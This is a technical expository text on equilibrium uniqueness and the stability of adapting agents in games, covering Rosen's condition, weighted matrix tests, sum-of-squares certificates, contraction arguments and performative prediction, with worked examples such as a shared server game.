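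Rosen's framework covers shared limits, but its uniqueness result then applies only to a special type of equilibrium, the *normalised equilibrium*, as Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016) explain in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*. There can still be many ordinary equilibria. An evaluator whose agents share a budget, quota or rate limit should therefore look at the constraints before the payoffs.

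### The matrix test

Checking the inequality for every pair of joint strategies sounds hopeless, but calculus reduces it to a check at single points. Let G(x) be the matrix of slopes of v, so that its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which agent i's payoff slope changes with agent j's strategy. (If strategies consist of several numbers, each entry becomes a block.) Let R be the diagonal matrix of the weights r_i, and let

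S(x) = (R·G(x) + G(x)ᵀ·R)/2.

This is the *symmetric part* of the weighted matrix. If S(x) is negative definite at every x, meaning that dᵀS(x)d < 0 for every non-zero direction d, the game satisfies diagonal strict concavity with those weights. With d = x − y, the weighted sum in Rosen's condition is the average of dᵀS d along the straight line from y to x, which is negative because dᵀS d is negative at every point on the line.

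In the shared server game, agent i's slope is 1 − x_i − b·x_j. With equal weights,

S = [ −1  −b ; −b  −1 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The payoffs are quadratic, so S is the same everywhere and one calculation settles the matter. Its eigenvalues are −1 − b and −1 + b. Both are negative exactly when |b| < 1, and the game is then strongly monotone with μ = 1 − |b|. At b = 0.5 the constant is 0.5.

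So b = 0.5 passes the test and b = 1.5 fails it. The value b = 0.5 arises when each unit of use lowers the user's payoff by 0.5 times the total load on the server, so both agents' use adds to congestion in the same way. With b = 1.5, the partner's use does more harm than that formula can produce.

The matrix varies from point to point when payoffs are not quadratic, and a proof then has to cover the worst point. Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky (2026), in *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, do this for investors who divide fixed budgets among projects. An investor who puts x into a project receives a·x/(c + total investment), where a is the project's scale and c is money already in it. With equal weights the game is strongly monotone, with μ equal to the smallest value, over all projects, of

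a·c/(c + B)³,

where B is the sum of all the investors' budgets. For projects with a = c = 1, μ is 1/8 when B = 1 but only 1/64 when B = 3. The equilibrium remains unique however much money comes in, but the guaranteed margin shrinks quickly.

### What Rosen's weights do

Cross-effects between real agents are rarely equal. Suppose that a heavy user's traffic slows a light user badly, while the light user barely affects the heavy one. Give agent 1 the slope 1 − x1 − 2·x2 and agent 2 the slope 1 − x2 − 0.3·x1. With equal weights,

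S = [ −1  −1.15 ; −1.15  −1 ].

Its determinant is 1 − 1.3225 = −0.3225, and a negative definite two-by-two matrix must have a positive one, so the test fails. With weights r1 = 0.15 and r2 = 1, the off-diagonal entry becomes −(0.15·2 + 1·0.3)/2 = −0.3, and

S = [ −0.15  −0.3 ; −0.3  −1 ].

The determinant is now 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06. Because it is positive and the diagonal entries are negative, the matrix is negative definite and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

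This may look like a trick, but the weights only change the units in which payoffs are measured. Multiplying agent 1's payoff by 0.15 is like converting it into another currency. No best response changes, so no equilibrium changes either. The unweighted test does depend on the units, and that is a defect of the test. (These weights have nothing to do with the weights of a neural network.)

For two agents with constant slopes like these, a suitable pair of weights exists whenever the product of the two cross-effects is below 1. Here the product is 0.6, and any ratio r1/r2 between about 0.034 and 0.666 works. If the cross-effects have opposite signs, so that one agent gains from the other's activity while the other loses, some pair of weights always cancels them, and the game passes however strong the cross-effects are. In the original game with b = 1.5, the product is 2.25, so no weights work.

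*Small-Gain Nash* (Sharma, 2025) gives a more extreme case, with cross-effects of 10 and 0.05. The unweighted matrix fails by a wide margin, but weights in the ratio 1 to 200 make it pass. With more than two agents, guessing weights is impractical. Sharma shows that the valid weights form a convex cone, a connected region without holes, and that standard eigenvalue software can search it efficiently.

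Sharma's method also works with bounds in place of exact slopes. Suppose the evaluator knows that agent i's slope falls by at least c_i per unit of its own strategy, and changes by at most L_ij per unit of agent j's. Build a matrix with 2·r_i·c_i on the diagonal and −(r_i·L_ij + r_j·L_ji) elsewhere. If it is positive definite, the equilibrium is unique. Because bounds discard signs, this test can fail when the exact test passes. Cross-effects of 3 and −3 pass the exact test, as just explained, but their bounds are both 3, which fails this one. If the bounds hold only in a convex part of the strategy space, the test shows only that this part contains at most one equilibrium, and others may lie outside it.

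A unique equilibrium can be a bad one. In the game with cross-effects 2 and 0.3, agent 2 uses the whole service and agent 1 gets nothing. This outcome is as predictable as it could be, but it will never satisfy an overseer who wants both agents to have a decent share.

### Games that fail the test and still have one equilibrium

Rosen's condition requires the inequality to hold for every pair of joint strategies, but the proof used it only for the two supposed equilibria. A game can therefore violate the condition for some pairs and still have only one equilibrium.

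The server example shows this with b = −1.5, where each agent's use helps the other (perhaps by keeping shared data in the server's memory). S then has an eigenvalue of +0.5, and the test fails for all weights. But each agent's slope is 1 − x_i + 1.5·x_j, which is never negative when uses lie between 0 and 1. Full use is therefore always the best response, so full use by both is the only equilibrium.

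Games with a finite list of actions fail Rosen's condition when agents choose probabilities over those actions. Each agent's expected payoff is then linear in its own probabilities, so the sum in the condition is zero when only one agent's strategy changes. The one-round prisoner's dilemma fails for this reason, even though mutual defection is its only equilibrium. An evaluator with a small table of options and payoffs should search the table for equilibria directly.

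Pricing needs more care. In the one-round duopoly that Calvano and colleagues simulated, if firm 2's price is held at the equilibrium value of 1.473, firm 1's profit has a single peak as a function of its own price, but the curve is already convex by a price of 1.9. The game is therefore not concave over the range of prices that matters, so Rosen's condition fails for all weights.

Best responses give another way to show that the one-round equilibrium at 1.473 is unique. When firm 2 changes its price slightly, firm 1's best response changes by q1·q2/(1 − q1) times as much, where q1 and q2 are the two firms' sales. The sales add up to less than 1, so this number is always smaller than q1 and therefore below 1. If there were two equilibria, one firm's price would differ between them by some amount d, and its rival's price would differ by at most d. The first firm's best responses would then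 differ by less than d, which is impossible because its equilibrium prices are its best responses and differ by exactly d.

*Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (2026) turns the same idea into a test for many prices. For each product, the test adds up the sizes of the effects that all other prices have on the slope of its revenue. The equilibrium is unique if, for some κ below 1, this sum is at most κ times the size of the effect of the product's own price, for every product and at every combination of prices. The test needs no weights or eigenvalues and can be done in a spreadsheet. The duopoly just described fails it where the profit curve bends upward, so here too the evaluator may have to work with the best responses themselves.

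Johnson, Diamandis and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Pro-rata Games*, study a different structure, in which players put assets into a pool. The pool pays out f(s) when the total is s, where f is concave with f(0) = 0, and each player receives a share of the payout in proportion to its contribution. Batches of trades on some cryptocurrency exchanges work roughly like this. Given mild conditions on f, the game has exactly one equilibrium. The proof compares two players within an equilibrium. Player i's slope is

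((s − x_i)/s²)·f(s) + (x_i/s)·f′(s).

At an equilibrium, everyone contributes something, f(s) is positive and this slope is zero, so f′(s) must be negative. If another player contributed more than player i, its first term would be smaller and its second more negative, so its slope would be negative and it would do better to contribute less. All contributions must therefore be equal, and then only one total is possible.

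Johnson and colleagues also say that such games can violate Rosen's condition. Their argument reverses the sign of the inequality, and their quadratic example actually satisfies the condition. The claim is nevertheless correct for other payouts. With two players and f(s) = s − s⁹, the unweighted S at the point (1, 0) is

[ −72  −36 ; −36  −16 ],

with determinant −144. Weights can repair this only if r1 is less than about 0.86 times r2. At (0, 1) the same is true with the players exchanged, and no weights can do both.

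Sometimes a change of variables makes the proof work. Altman and colleagues consider bidders who divide a resource such as network capacity. Each pays its bid and receives a share equal to that bid divided by the total of all bids. Hajek and Gopalakrishnan had already shown that the equilibrium is unique, but the matrix test fails for every choice of weights, even with two bidders who value the resource in direct proportion to their share. When one bidder bids nothing, the other's diagonal entry is zero, and no negative definite matrix has a zero on its diagonal. In this simple case, with equal weights, the test fails only when a bid is zero.

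Their generalised condition compares scaled strategies. Choose a function T(x) that is positive at any equilibrium, and require

Σ_i r_i (x_i/T(x) − y_i/T(y))·(T(x)·v_i(x) − T(y)·v_i(y)) < 0

whenever the scaled strategies differ. Rosen's condition is the case T = 1. A proof much like the one above then shows that all equilibria have the same scaled strategies. For the bidders, let T be the total of all bids, so that x_i/T is agent i's share. If U_i is the value that agent i places on its share s_i, then T·v_i equals U_i′(s_i)·(1 − s_i) − T. The final −T cancels from the sum because shares always add up to 1, and what remains of T·v_i falls as an agent's share rises. The sum is therefore negative and the shares are unique. Any active bidder's first-order condition then fixes the total.

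All these examples concern one fully known game. The position is different for an evaluator who knows the technology but not what each agent is allowed to do. Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, studies n players who spread their demand over shared resources, each with a cost per unit f(s) that depends on its total load s. Every such game is monotone if and only if the available cost functions satisfy

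s·f″(s) ≤ (2(n + 1)/(n − 1))·f′(s).

Strict monotonicity also requires f(s) + s·f′(s) to always increase with s. For costs that grow as a power of the load, the limit is the seventh power with two players, the fifth with three, and the third if the number of players is unknown.

Harks then proves a converse, which holds for classes of games but not for single games. Suppose a set of cost functions is closed under rescaling and adding constants. If every n-player game built from these functions has a unique equilibrium, whatever convex strategy sets the players have, then the functions satisfy the conditions for strict monotonicity. The payout s − s⁹ amounts to a cost that grows as the eighth power of the load, just over the limit for two players. The pro-rata game with this payout has one equilibrium, but some other two-player game whose costs are scaled and shifted copies of this one has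 several. If a service is open to customers with unknown constraints, failing the monotonicity test is therefore a real warning that it may have several equilibria.

### Certificates for payoffs with a formula

When S(x) varies with x, we have to check that it is negative definite at every x. This is hard in general, even for polynomial payoffs. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* that deciding whether such a game is monotone is NP-hard as soon as one agent's payoff has degree three or more in its own strategy. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for all such games.

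The proof starts with any polynomial p of several variables on a box. Agent 1 controls some of the variables, agent 2 controls the rest, and both receive p as their payoff. The list of slopes v is then the gradient of p, so the game is monotone exactly when p is concave. Ahmadi and Hall had already shown that deciding whether a polynomial is concave on a box is NP-hard for degree three or more, so deciding whether the game is monotone is NP-hard too. Quadratic payoffs avoid this difficulty because their matrix of second derivatives is constant.

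Proving monotonicity is hard in the worst case, but Leon and colleagues give a method that often finds a proof when one exists.

1. Compute S(x), with all weights equal to 1. Its entries are polynomials in x.
2. For a direction d of length 1, form dᵀS(x)d, which is a polynomial in x and d together. The game is monotone exactly when this polynomial is never positive on the allowed set.
3. Look for the smallest number λ such that λ − dᵀS(x)d is a sum of terms that are visibly non-negative there. Squares of polynomials qualify, and so do squares multiplied by an expression that the rules of the game keep non-negative, such as x1·(1 − x1). The method may also add any multiple of an expression that is always zero, such as 1 − dᵀd.
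4. Cap the degree of these terms at a chosen level. The search then becomes a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve in polynomial time.
5. If λ is zero or less, the game is monotone. If λ is below zero, it is strongly monotone with μ at least −λ, and its equilibrium is unique. If λ is positive, raise the level and try again.

In the shared server game with b = 0.5, a person can do this by hand. In this case, −dᵀSd = d1² + d2² + d1·d2. Since d1² + d2² = 1, we can write λ = −0.5 as −0.5·(d1² + d2²), and λ − dᵀSd becomes 0.5·(d1 + d2)². This is never negative, so μ is at least 0.5. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the square, without trusting the software or the person who found it.

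As the level rises, the bound never gets worse, and it converges to the largest eigenvalue of S(x) over the allowed set. If that eigenvalue is negative, the bound will be negative at some finite level, which proves it. But nobody knows in advance which level is needed, and a positive λ at any given level doesn't show whether the eigenvalue is negative. An evaluator who wants to use Rosen's weights can multiply the payoffs by them before starting.

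Leon and colleagues tried the method on a two-player game with payoffs of degree four. At level 4 it took about 0.05 seconds on a laptop to return λ = −1, which proves that the equilibrium is unique. A program for a randomly generated game of degree eight took about 38 seconds. They quote a rule of thumb that problems of degree four or six are limited to roughly a dozen variables. The method uses a component of d for every component of x, so the players' strategies can contain only about six numbers in total. That is enough for a few hotels that each choose one or two prices, but far too few for policies with thousands of parameters.

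A failed certificate raises the question of how far the game is from passing. Leon and colleagues answer it with another semidefinite program, which finds the payoffs closest to the original ones for which a certificate exists. They measure distance by the largest change in any coefficient. In one example, player 1 makes two moves but cannot recall everything that happened before the second. Player 1's payoff is

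10·x1·x2 + 2·x1·y + 2·x2·y − 6·x1 − 6·x2 − 2·y + 1,

where x1 and x2 are player 1's probabilities of choosing "left" at its two decisions and y is a probability that player 2 chooses. Player 2 receives the negative of this. The game has no equilibrium at all, and the method returns λ ≈ 10. The closest certified game gives player 1

−8·x1·y − 8·x2·y − 16·x1 − 16·x2 − 12·y − 9,

at a distance of 10.

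The second formula is very different from the first. Most of the difference is unnecessary, because only the term 10·x1·x2 causes the failure. Deleting only that term is also a change of 10, but once one coefficient has moved by 10, all the others can move as far without increasing this measure. An evaluator should choose a measure that penalises every change. An evaluator should also not use the repaired game as evidence about the original. Both repaired versions have an equilibrium at x1 = x2 = 0 with y = 1, which is not an equilibrium of the original game because player 1 can raise its payoff there from −1 to 1 by changing both of its choices.

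### Refuting the condition with sampled payoffs

Often the evaluator has a simulator but no formula for the payoffs. The evaluator can still estimate agent i's slope at a joint strategy by raising and lowering i's strategy slightly with the others fixed, then dividing the change in i's payoff by the change in its strategy. Each measurement is a small frozen-partner test. The usual test covers only one agent against one set of partners, whereas checking Rosen's condition requires the slopes of every agent at two or more joint strategies.

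A single pair of points can refute monotonicity. Take (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the shared server game. With b = 1.5 the slopes are (0, −0.5) at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0) at (0, 1), so

(v(x) − v(y))·(x − y) = (0.5)(1) + (−0.5)(−1) = +1.

The game is not monotone. With b = 0.5, the same calculation gives (−0.5)(1) + (0.5)(−1) = −1, as the condition requires. Barring measurement error, a positive result proves that a game is not monotone, but a negative result is only consistent with monotonicity.

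Keeping each agent's part of the sum separate shows whether weights could help. With b = 1.5 both parts are +0.5, so every positive weighting gives a positive total, and this one pair rules out diagonal strict concavity. In the game with cross-effects 2 and 0.3, the same two points give +1 for agent 1 and −0.7 for agent 2. The unweighted total of +0.3 violates the condition, but any weights with r1 below 0.7·r2 make the total negative. Each sampled pair adds one such linear inequality, and a linear program can check whether any weights satisfy them all. Two different equilibria always give parts that are zero or positive for every agent, as the uniqueness proof showed. However, a pair of points that gives such parts does not prove that there are two equilibria. With b = −1.5, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) give +0.5 for both agents, and that game has only one equilibrium.

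Random sampling can easily miss a violation. With b = 1.5, about 27% of the possible directions from one point to the other reveal it. With b = 1.05, only about 10% do, so 20 pairs with random directions would all pass about one time in eight. The violating directions can be much rarer when there are many agents. It is better to estimate S at a few points, find the direction in which dᵀSd is largest, and sample a pair along it. A total slightly above zero may also be due to simulation noise, which is magnified when dividing by a small change in strategy.

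A finite sample cannot prove the condition by itself, because the condition might fail between the sampled points. A proof also needs a bound on how fast S can change, and that bound must come from outside the sample. Suppose that every joint strategy lies within a distance δ of a sampled point, that the largest eigenvalue of S at the sampled points is at most −m, and that S changes by at most K per unit of distance. If K·δ is less than m, then S is negative definite everywhere. For quadratic payoffs, S is constant, so K is zero and one point is enough. For a neural network in a simulator, K may be unknown, and estimating it from the same samples would not complete the proof, because S might change faster between them than the estimate suggests.

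## Checking that adapting agents return to the equilibrium

Even if a game has only one equilibrium, adapting agents may never settle there. The same agents can return to the equilibrium if they change their strategies in turn, but move ever further from it if they all change at once. An evaluator therefore has to specify what each agent responds to, and when and by how much it changes its strategy.

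### Updates that shrink every distance

Suppose the agents adapt in rounds, and let T(x) be the joint strategy that follows x. The rule T is a *contraction* if some number q below 1 satisfies

|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ q·|x − y|

for all joint strategies x and y, where the bars stand for distance. The *contraction theorem*, due to the mathematician Stefan Banach, applies when the set of joint strategies is closed and T never leads out of it. In that case T leaves exactly one joint strategy x* unchanged. From any starting point, the agents' distance from x* after t rounds is at most q^t times the distance at the start.

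T cannot leave two different points unchanged, because the distance between them would stay the same and a contraction has to shrink it. Each round moves the agents at most q times as far as the previous one, so the total distance they move is finite and they converge to some point. Because T is continuous, it leaves that point unchanged.

When agents play best responses, the points that T leaves unchanged are the equilibria, so q below 1 proves that the equilibrium is both unique and stable. In the shared server with two agents and b = 0.5, each agent's best response is 1 − 0.5·x_j. If two joint strategies differ by d1 and d2, the next ones differ by −0.5·d2 and −0.5·d1, so q is 0.5. If agent 1 jumps to 0.9 while agent 2 is at the equilibrium value of 2/3, then in the next round agent 1 returns to 2/3 and agent 2 drops to 0.55. In the round after that, agent 2 returns to 2/3 and agent 1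 moves to 0.725. The distance from equilibrium halves each round, from 0.233 to 0.117 to 0.058, and after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the disturbance remains.

Whether best responses are a contraction can depend on how we measure distance. In the game with cross-effects of 2 and 0.3, a change of 0.1 in agent 2's use can move agent 1's best response by 0.2, so the ordinary distance may double in one round. Over two rounds, however, a disturbance shrinks to at most 0.6 times its size. If we divide agent 1's deviations by 2.58 and take the larger of the two agents' deviations as the distance, best responses become a contraction with q ≈ 0.77. This is enough to show that the agents return to the equilibrium, because deviations that shrink to zero on one scale also do so on the other.

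When no single q works everywhere, an evaluator can still study small disturbances. Near the equilibrium, one round multiplies the list of deviations by a matrix M, whose entries are the rates at which each agent's next strategy changes with each agent's current strategy. If every eigenvalue of M has absolute value below 1, the agents return to the equilibrium after a small enough disturbance. If any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, almost every small disturbance grows.

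Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, applied this test to two firms that choose how much effort to put into a contest. Best responses spiral towards the contest's only equilibrium if the abler firm is less than 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times as able as the other, and away from it if the ratio is larger. So two agents can fail to reach even a unique equilibrium if their abilities differ too much.

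### Continuous adjustment along the payoff slopes

Agents can also adjust continuously instead of jumping to a best response, with each agent changing its strategy at a rate equal to its payoff slope v_i(x). Rosen proved in 1965 that if a game satisfies diagonal strict concavity, this kind of adjustment leads to the game's only equilibrium.

The proof tracks a weighted distance from the equilibrium x*,

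V = ½·Σ_i r_i·|x_i − x_i*|²,

where the r_i are Rosen's weights. V changes at the rate Σ_i r_i·v_i(x)·(x_i − x_i*). Under Rosen's condition, the argument that Sakos and colleagues use for their corrected gradient step shows that this rate is negative whenever the agents are away from x*, so V keeps falling. In a strongly monotone game, the ordinary distance falls at least as fast as e^(−μt).

The agents can adjust at different speeds. If agent i moves at s_i times its slope, where s_i is any positive constant, replacing r_i by r_i/s_i in V gives the same rate of change. The result therefore still holds if one hotel reacts ten times as fast as its neighbour. This makes convergence much easier to secure with continuous adjustment than with best responses, but real agents move in steps, which must be small enough for the result to carry over.

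### Networks and the number of agents

With many agents, an evaluator needs conditions that account for who affects whom. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) studies games in which each agent responds to a weighted sum of the others' strategies. The matrix G contains the weights, and G_ij is the influence of agent j on agent i. Let κ1 be the slowest rate at which any agent's payoff slope falls as its own strategy rises, and let κ2 be the largest change in any agent's payoff slope per unit change in the weighted sum. In the shared server example, κ1 is 1, κ2 is b, and every G_ij between two different agents is 1.

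Parise and Ozdaglar's conditions all require κ1 to exceed κ2 times some measure of the network.

| Measure of the network | Value if all N agents affect one another equally | What the condition guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm: the most that G can stretch a list of numbers | N − 1 | One equilibrium; best responses converge whether agents move together, in turn or continuously |
| Largest row sum: the greatest total influence on any one agent | N − 1 | The same |
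| Size of G's most negative eigenvalue | 1 | One equilibrium; agents that move continuously towards their best responses converge, but simultaneous best responses may not |

The guarantees in the bottom row need extra assumptions. It is enough that influence is mutual, more use by one agent makes use less worthwhile for the others, all agents react equally strongly, and payoffs are quadratic in an agent's own strategy. The shared server meets all of these when b is positive. The spectral-norm and row-sum conditions don't need these assumptions. Under either condition, best responses are a contraction once each agent's deviations are suitably scaled, so the contraction theorem applies.

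With b = 0.5, the spectral-norm and row-sum conditions require 0.5·(N − 1) to be below 1, which holds only for two agents. The eigenvalue condition requires only that 0.5 be below 1, so it holds for any number of agents. With three or more agents, the game therefore passes the check for a single equilibrium, but simultaneous best responses are not guaranteed to lead to it.

A system can be stable even if it fails both the spectral-norm and row-sum conditions. Suppose three agents react to a leader that ignores them. The spectral norm is √3 and the largest row sum is 1, so the row-sum condition guarantees convergence only for b below 1. But best responses settle in two rounds for any b, because the leader chooses its use once and the others then adjust to it.

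Removing links to simplify a model can change whether its equilibrium is unique, so an evaluator can't assume that a sparser network is safer. With b = 0.7 and four agents who all affect one another, the eigenvalue condition guarantees one equilibrium. If the agents instead form a ring, where each affects only its two neighbours, all three measures become 2, the conditions fail, and the game has several equilibria. In one of them, two agents on opposite sides of the ring use 1 while the other two use nothing, and in another the pairs swap roles.

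### Four agents that overshoot

When four agents share the server with b = 0.5, agent i's payoff slope is 1 − x_i minus half the total use of the other three. The matrix of slopes has −1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, with eigenvalues −2.5 (once) and −0.5 (three times), so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 0.5, the same constant as with two agents. In the only equilibrium, each agent uses 0.4 and earns 0.08.

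With the other three agents frozen at 0.4, agent 1's payoff is 0.08 − (x1 − 0.4)²/2, the same as in the two-agent game with b = 1.5 and the partner frozen at 0.4. The frozen-partner test therefore gives identical scores in both games, even though the four-agent game has one equilibrium and the two-agent game has three.

Now suppose all four agents play best responses at once. If they all use 0.4 + d, each one's best response is 0.4 − 1.5·d. Starting from 0.42, they move to 0.37, 0.445, 0.333, 0.501, 0.248, 0.628, 0.058 and 0.913. From the ninth round on, they alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0. Each agent earns −1 when they all use the full service and 0 when they all use none of it, an average of −0.5 a round.

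Each agent does what would be best if the others stayed put, but all four make the same correction, so together they overcorrect. Differences between the agents, however, shrink. If two agents start slightly above 0.4 and the other two equally far below, their deviations halve every round.

Economists have long known this result. In Cournot competition with a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs, a firm's best response falls by half a unit for each extra unit its rivals produce. This is the shared server with b = 0.5 in other units. Theocharis showed in 1960 that simultaneous best responses converge with two firms, oscillate forever with three, and move away from equilibrium with four or more. Puu (2006) points out that Palander had made the argument twenty years before Theocharis, and according to Puu (2008), Palander presented much of it at a conference in 1936. Both Palander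 and Theocharis studied only small disturbances, so they did not need to consider that output cannot be negative.

In *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proved that, with that limit, simultaneous best responses always lead either to the equilibrium or to a two-round cycle, for any number of firms and even if their costs differ. They also give algorithms that find the possible cycles in time proportional to the number of firms. In this simple kind of market, an evaluator could therefore list the cycles that the frozen-partner test left out.

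If the agents move one at a time, they do reach the equilibrium. The reason is that a single function, called a *potential*, rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff. For the shared server it is

P = Σ_i (x_i − x_i²/2) − b·(sum of x_i·x_j over all pairs).

With b = 0.5, P has a single peak at the equilibrium, and each best response raises P. Starting again from 0.42 each, all four agents are within 0.01 of 0.4 after each has moved twice in turn. When they all move at once, each agent's move would raise P if the others stayed still, but their combined move can overshoot the peak.

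The timetable for updates is therefore part of the adaptation rule. If one vendor supplies all four agents and updates them on the same night, the calculation for simultaneous moves applies. If four owners retrain in different weeks, each responding to the others' current behavior, the calculation for moves in turn is a closer approximation.

However, Parise and Ozdaglar note that when a strongly monotone game has no potential, best responses can fail to converge even if agents take turns. For example, suppose agent 1's payoff slope is 2 − x1 − 3·x2 and agent 2's is 3·x1 − x2 − 1, with both strategies between 0 and 1. Agent 2's best response rises as x1 rises, while agent 1's falls as x2 rises. The cross-effects cancel in the symmetric part of the matrix, so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1, and its only equilibrium is 0.5 each. If agent 2 drifts to 0.51, agent 1 moves to 0.47 and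 agent 2 then moves to 0.41, which is nine times as far from equilibrium and on the other side. After a few more moves, the strategies cycle through the four corners of the strategy space forever.

### How large a step can be

Agents that move only part of the way to their best response are less likely to overshoot. In a gradient step of size s, each agent adds s times its payoff slope to its strategy. In the shared server example, the slope equals the best response minus the current use (as long as the best response is not cut off at zero), so a step of size s takes the agent a fraction s of the way to its best response, and a step of size 1 takes it all the way.

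With four agents and b = 0.5, a gradient step of size s multiplies a deviation shared by all four agents by 1 − 2.5·s and multiplies differences between them by 1 − 0.5·s. The shared deviation shrinks only if 1 − 2.5·s is above −1, so s must be below 0.8.

| Adaptation rule | Four agents with b = 0.5, all starting slightly above 0.4 |
|---|---|
| Best responses, all at once | End up alternating between 0 and 1 |
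| Best responses, one agent at a time | Return to 0.4 |
| Continuous adjustment | Return to 0.4 |
| Gradient steps below 0.8, all at once | Return to 0.4 |
| Gradient steps above 0.8, all at once | Move away from 0.4 |

The limit falls as agents join, and for N agents with b = 0.5 it is 4/(N + 1). Agents that always move halfway to their best response will settle in a group of six, oscillate in a group of seven, and move away from equilibrium in a group of eight. An evaluator who found the group stable with six members therefore could not assume it would stay stable as others joined, even if no agent became more aggressive.

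For a strongly monotone game in general, suppose that v changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a gradient step from x and from y, the squared distance between the results is

|x − y|² + 2s·(v(x) − v(y))·(x − y) + s²·|v(x) − v(y)|²,

which is at most (1 − 2sμ + s²L²)·|x − y|². The step is a contraction if this factor is below 1, that is, if

s < 2μ/L².

Keeping the agents inside their allowed ranges can only reduce the distance further. The bound guarantees convergence but is sometimes much stricter than necessary. For the four agents, μ is 0.5 and L is 2.5, so the bound allows steps up to 0.16, although steps up to 0.8 work. In the chasing game, the bound is 2/10 = 0.2, and convergence stops at exactly that step size.

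If a game is monotone but not strongly monotone, μ is zero and the bound allows no step at all. The standard example gives agent 1 the payoff x1·x2 and agent 2 the payoff −x1·x2, with both strategies between −1 and 1. The only equilibrium is at zero. The slopes are x2 for agent 1 and −x1 for agent 2, so a simultaneous gradient step leads to (x1 + s·x2, x2 − s·x1). Its squared distance from the equilibrium is

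(x1 + s·x2)² + (x2 − s·x1)² = (1 + s²)·(x1² + x2²).

The cross terms cancel, so the distance grows at any step size. With s = 0.1 it grows by half a per cent per step, which a short test could easily miss, but it doubles in about 140 steps. In continuous time the agents circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

### Retraining on data that the agents have shaped

Owners of deployed models often use neither of these rules. They collect recent data, fit a new model and release it, which changes the data that everyone collects next. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) studied when this process converges in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*. In their model, player i's data come from a distribution D_i(x) that depends on the joint choice of models x. At each retraining, the players find the models that are best for the current data, treating the data as fixed. Each retraining therefore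 makes the same assumption as a frozen-partner test.

Their condition uses three kinds of constant:

- α is the strong monotonicity constant of the game with the data held fixed. When each player's loss depends only on its own model, it measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit.
- β_i is the most that the slope of player i's loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.
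- γ_i is the most that player i's data distribution moves when the joint models move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that data points must travel to turn one into the other, by the shortest plan.

If

ρ = √(Σ_i (β_i·γ_i/α)²)

is below 1, retraining has exactly one resting point, and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by at most ρ.

The proof is another contraction argument. Suppose the players retrain from two different joint models, x and x′, and arrive at y and y′. The difference in the data changes the loss slopes by at most √(Σ_i β_i²·γ_i²) times |x − x′|. By strong monotonicity, the best models move by at most 1/α times the change in the slopes. Together, these bounds give |y − y′| ≤ ρ·|x − x′|.

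The condition is harder to meet with more players. If β_i·γ_i/α is 0.4 for every player, ρ is 0.4·√N, which is 0.98 for six players and 1.06 for seven. If the players update the model by single gradient steps instead of refitting it, the proof for steps of size α/L² holds only if ρ is below about 0.29. Narang and colleagues prove that smaller steps converge for every ρ below 1, apart from a residual error due to random noise in the data.

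Narang and colleagues call the resting point *performatively stable*: each model is the best one for the data that the models generate, but no player accounts for its own effect on the data, so the point is usually not a Nash equilibrium. The shared server shows the difference if an agent's own use also reduces the value of the service. Suppose each unit of use is worth z_i = 1 − 0.25·x_i − 0.5·x_j to agent i, whose payoff is z_i·x_i − x_i²/2. The agent's owner reads z_i from last month's logs, treats it as fixed and sets x_i = z_i.

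Here α and β_i are 1, γ_i is about 0.56 and ρ is about 0.79, so retraining converges. Both agents end up at 0.571 and earn 0.163. In the Nash equilibrium, where each agent allows for its own effect on z_i, both would use 0.5 and earn 0.188. An evaluator who had proved that 0.5 is the only Nash equilibrium and that retraining converges might wrongly conclude that it converges to 0.5. It is safer to compute the adaptation rule's fixed point and test near it.

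Retraining sometimes has no fixed point. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example in which one learner's model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise. A learner that fits each new model to the latest outcome predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and is wrong every time. The outcome can jump like this wherever an organisation acts on a cutoff. If a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, a small change in the prediction can change the outcome a lot. No finite γ_i exists in such a case, so the condition of Narang and colleagues cannot hold.

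### Cycles and chaos around a single equilibrium

Past the stability limit, the four agents move in a regular cycle, but other groups may not. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies agents that all predict the same outcome with linear models, as hedge funds might predict a price that their own trades affect. Agent i's model shifts the outcome in proportion to an influence λ_i, and L is now the sum of all the influences. In each *exponentiated gradient* update, an agent multiplies every coefficient of its model by e^(−η·slope), where η is the learning rate and the slope is that of its loss with respect to that coefficient. It then rescales the coefficients so that they add up to 1.

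As long as the features the agents use are not redundant, this system has exactly one performatively stable point, which also minimises the agents' total loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for given influences and under some technical conditions, the agents converge to this point if their learning rates are small enough. They also prove that in models with two features, under a mild condition on how the features are correlated, if all agents share the same learning rate, there is a threshold L* above which the system is chaotic. A smaller learning rate raises this threshold, but the threshold exists however small the rate is.

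In their simulated example, agents that start with the same model stay identical, so one number p, the weight on the first feature, describes them all. It follows the rule

p ← p / [p + (1 − p)·e^(u·(p − 0.7))], with u = 20·η·(1 + L).

The equilibrium is p = 0.7. Near it, each update multiplies a deviation by 1 − 0.21·u, so the agents return only if u is below about 9.5. With a learning rate of 0.05, this requires a total influence below about 8.5. Eight agents with an influence of 1 each would settle at 0.7, and adding a ninth would make the group oscillate. In the simulation with L = 14, both p and the loss fluctuate with no visible pattern. Cutting the learning rate to 0.025 would raise the limit on total influence to about 18.

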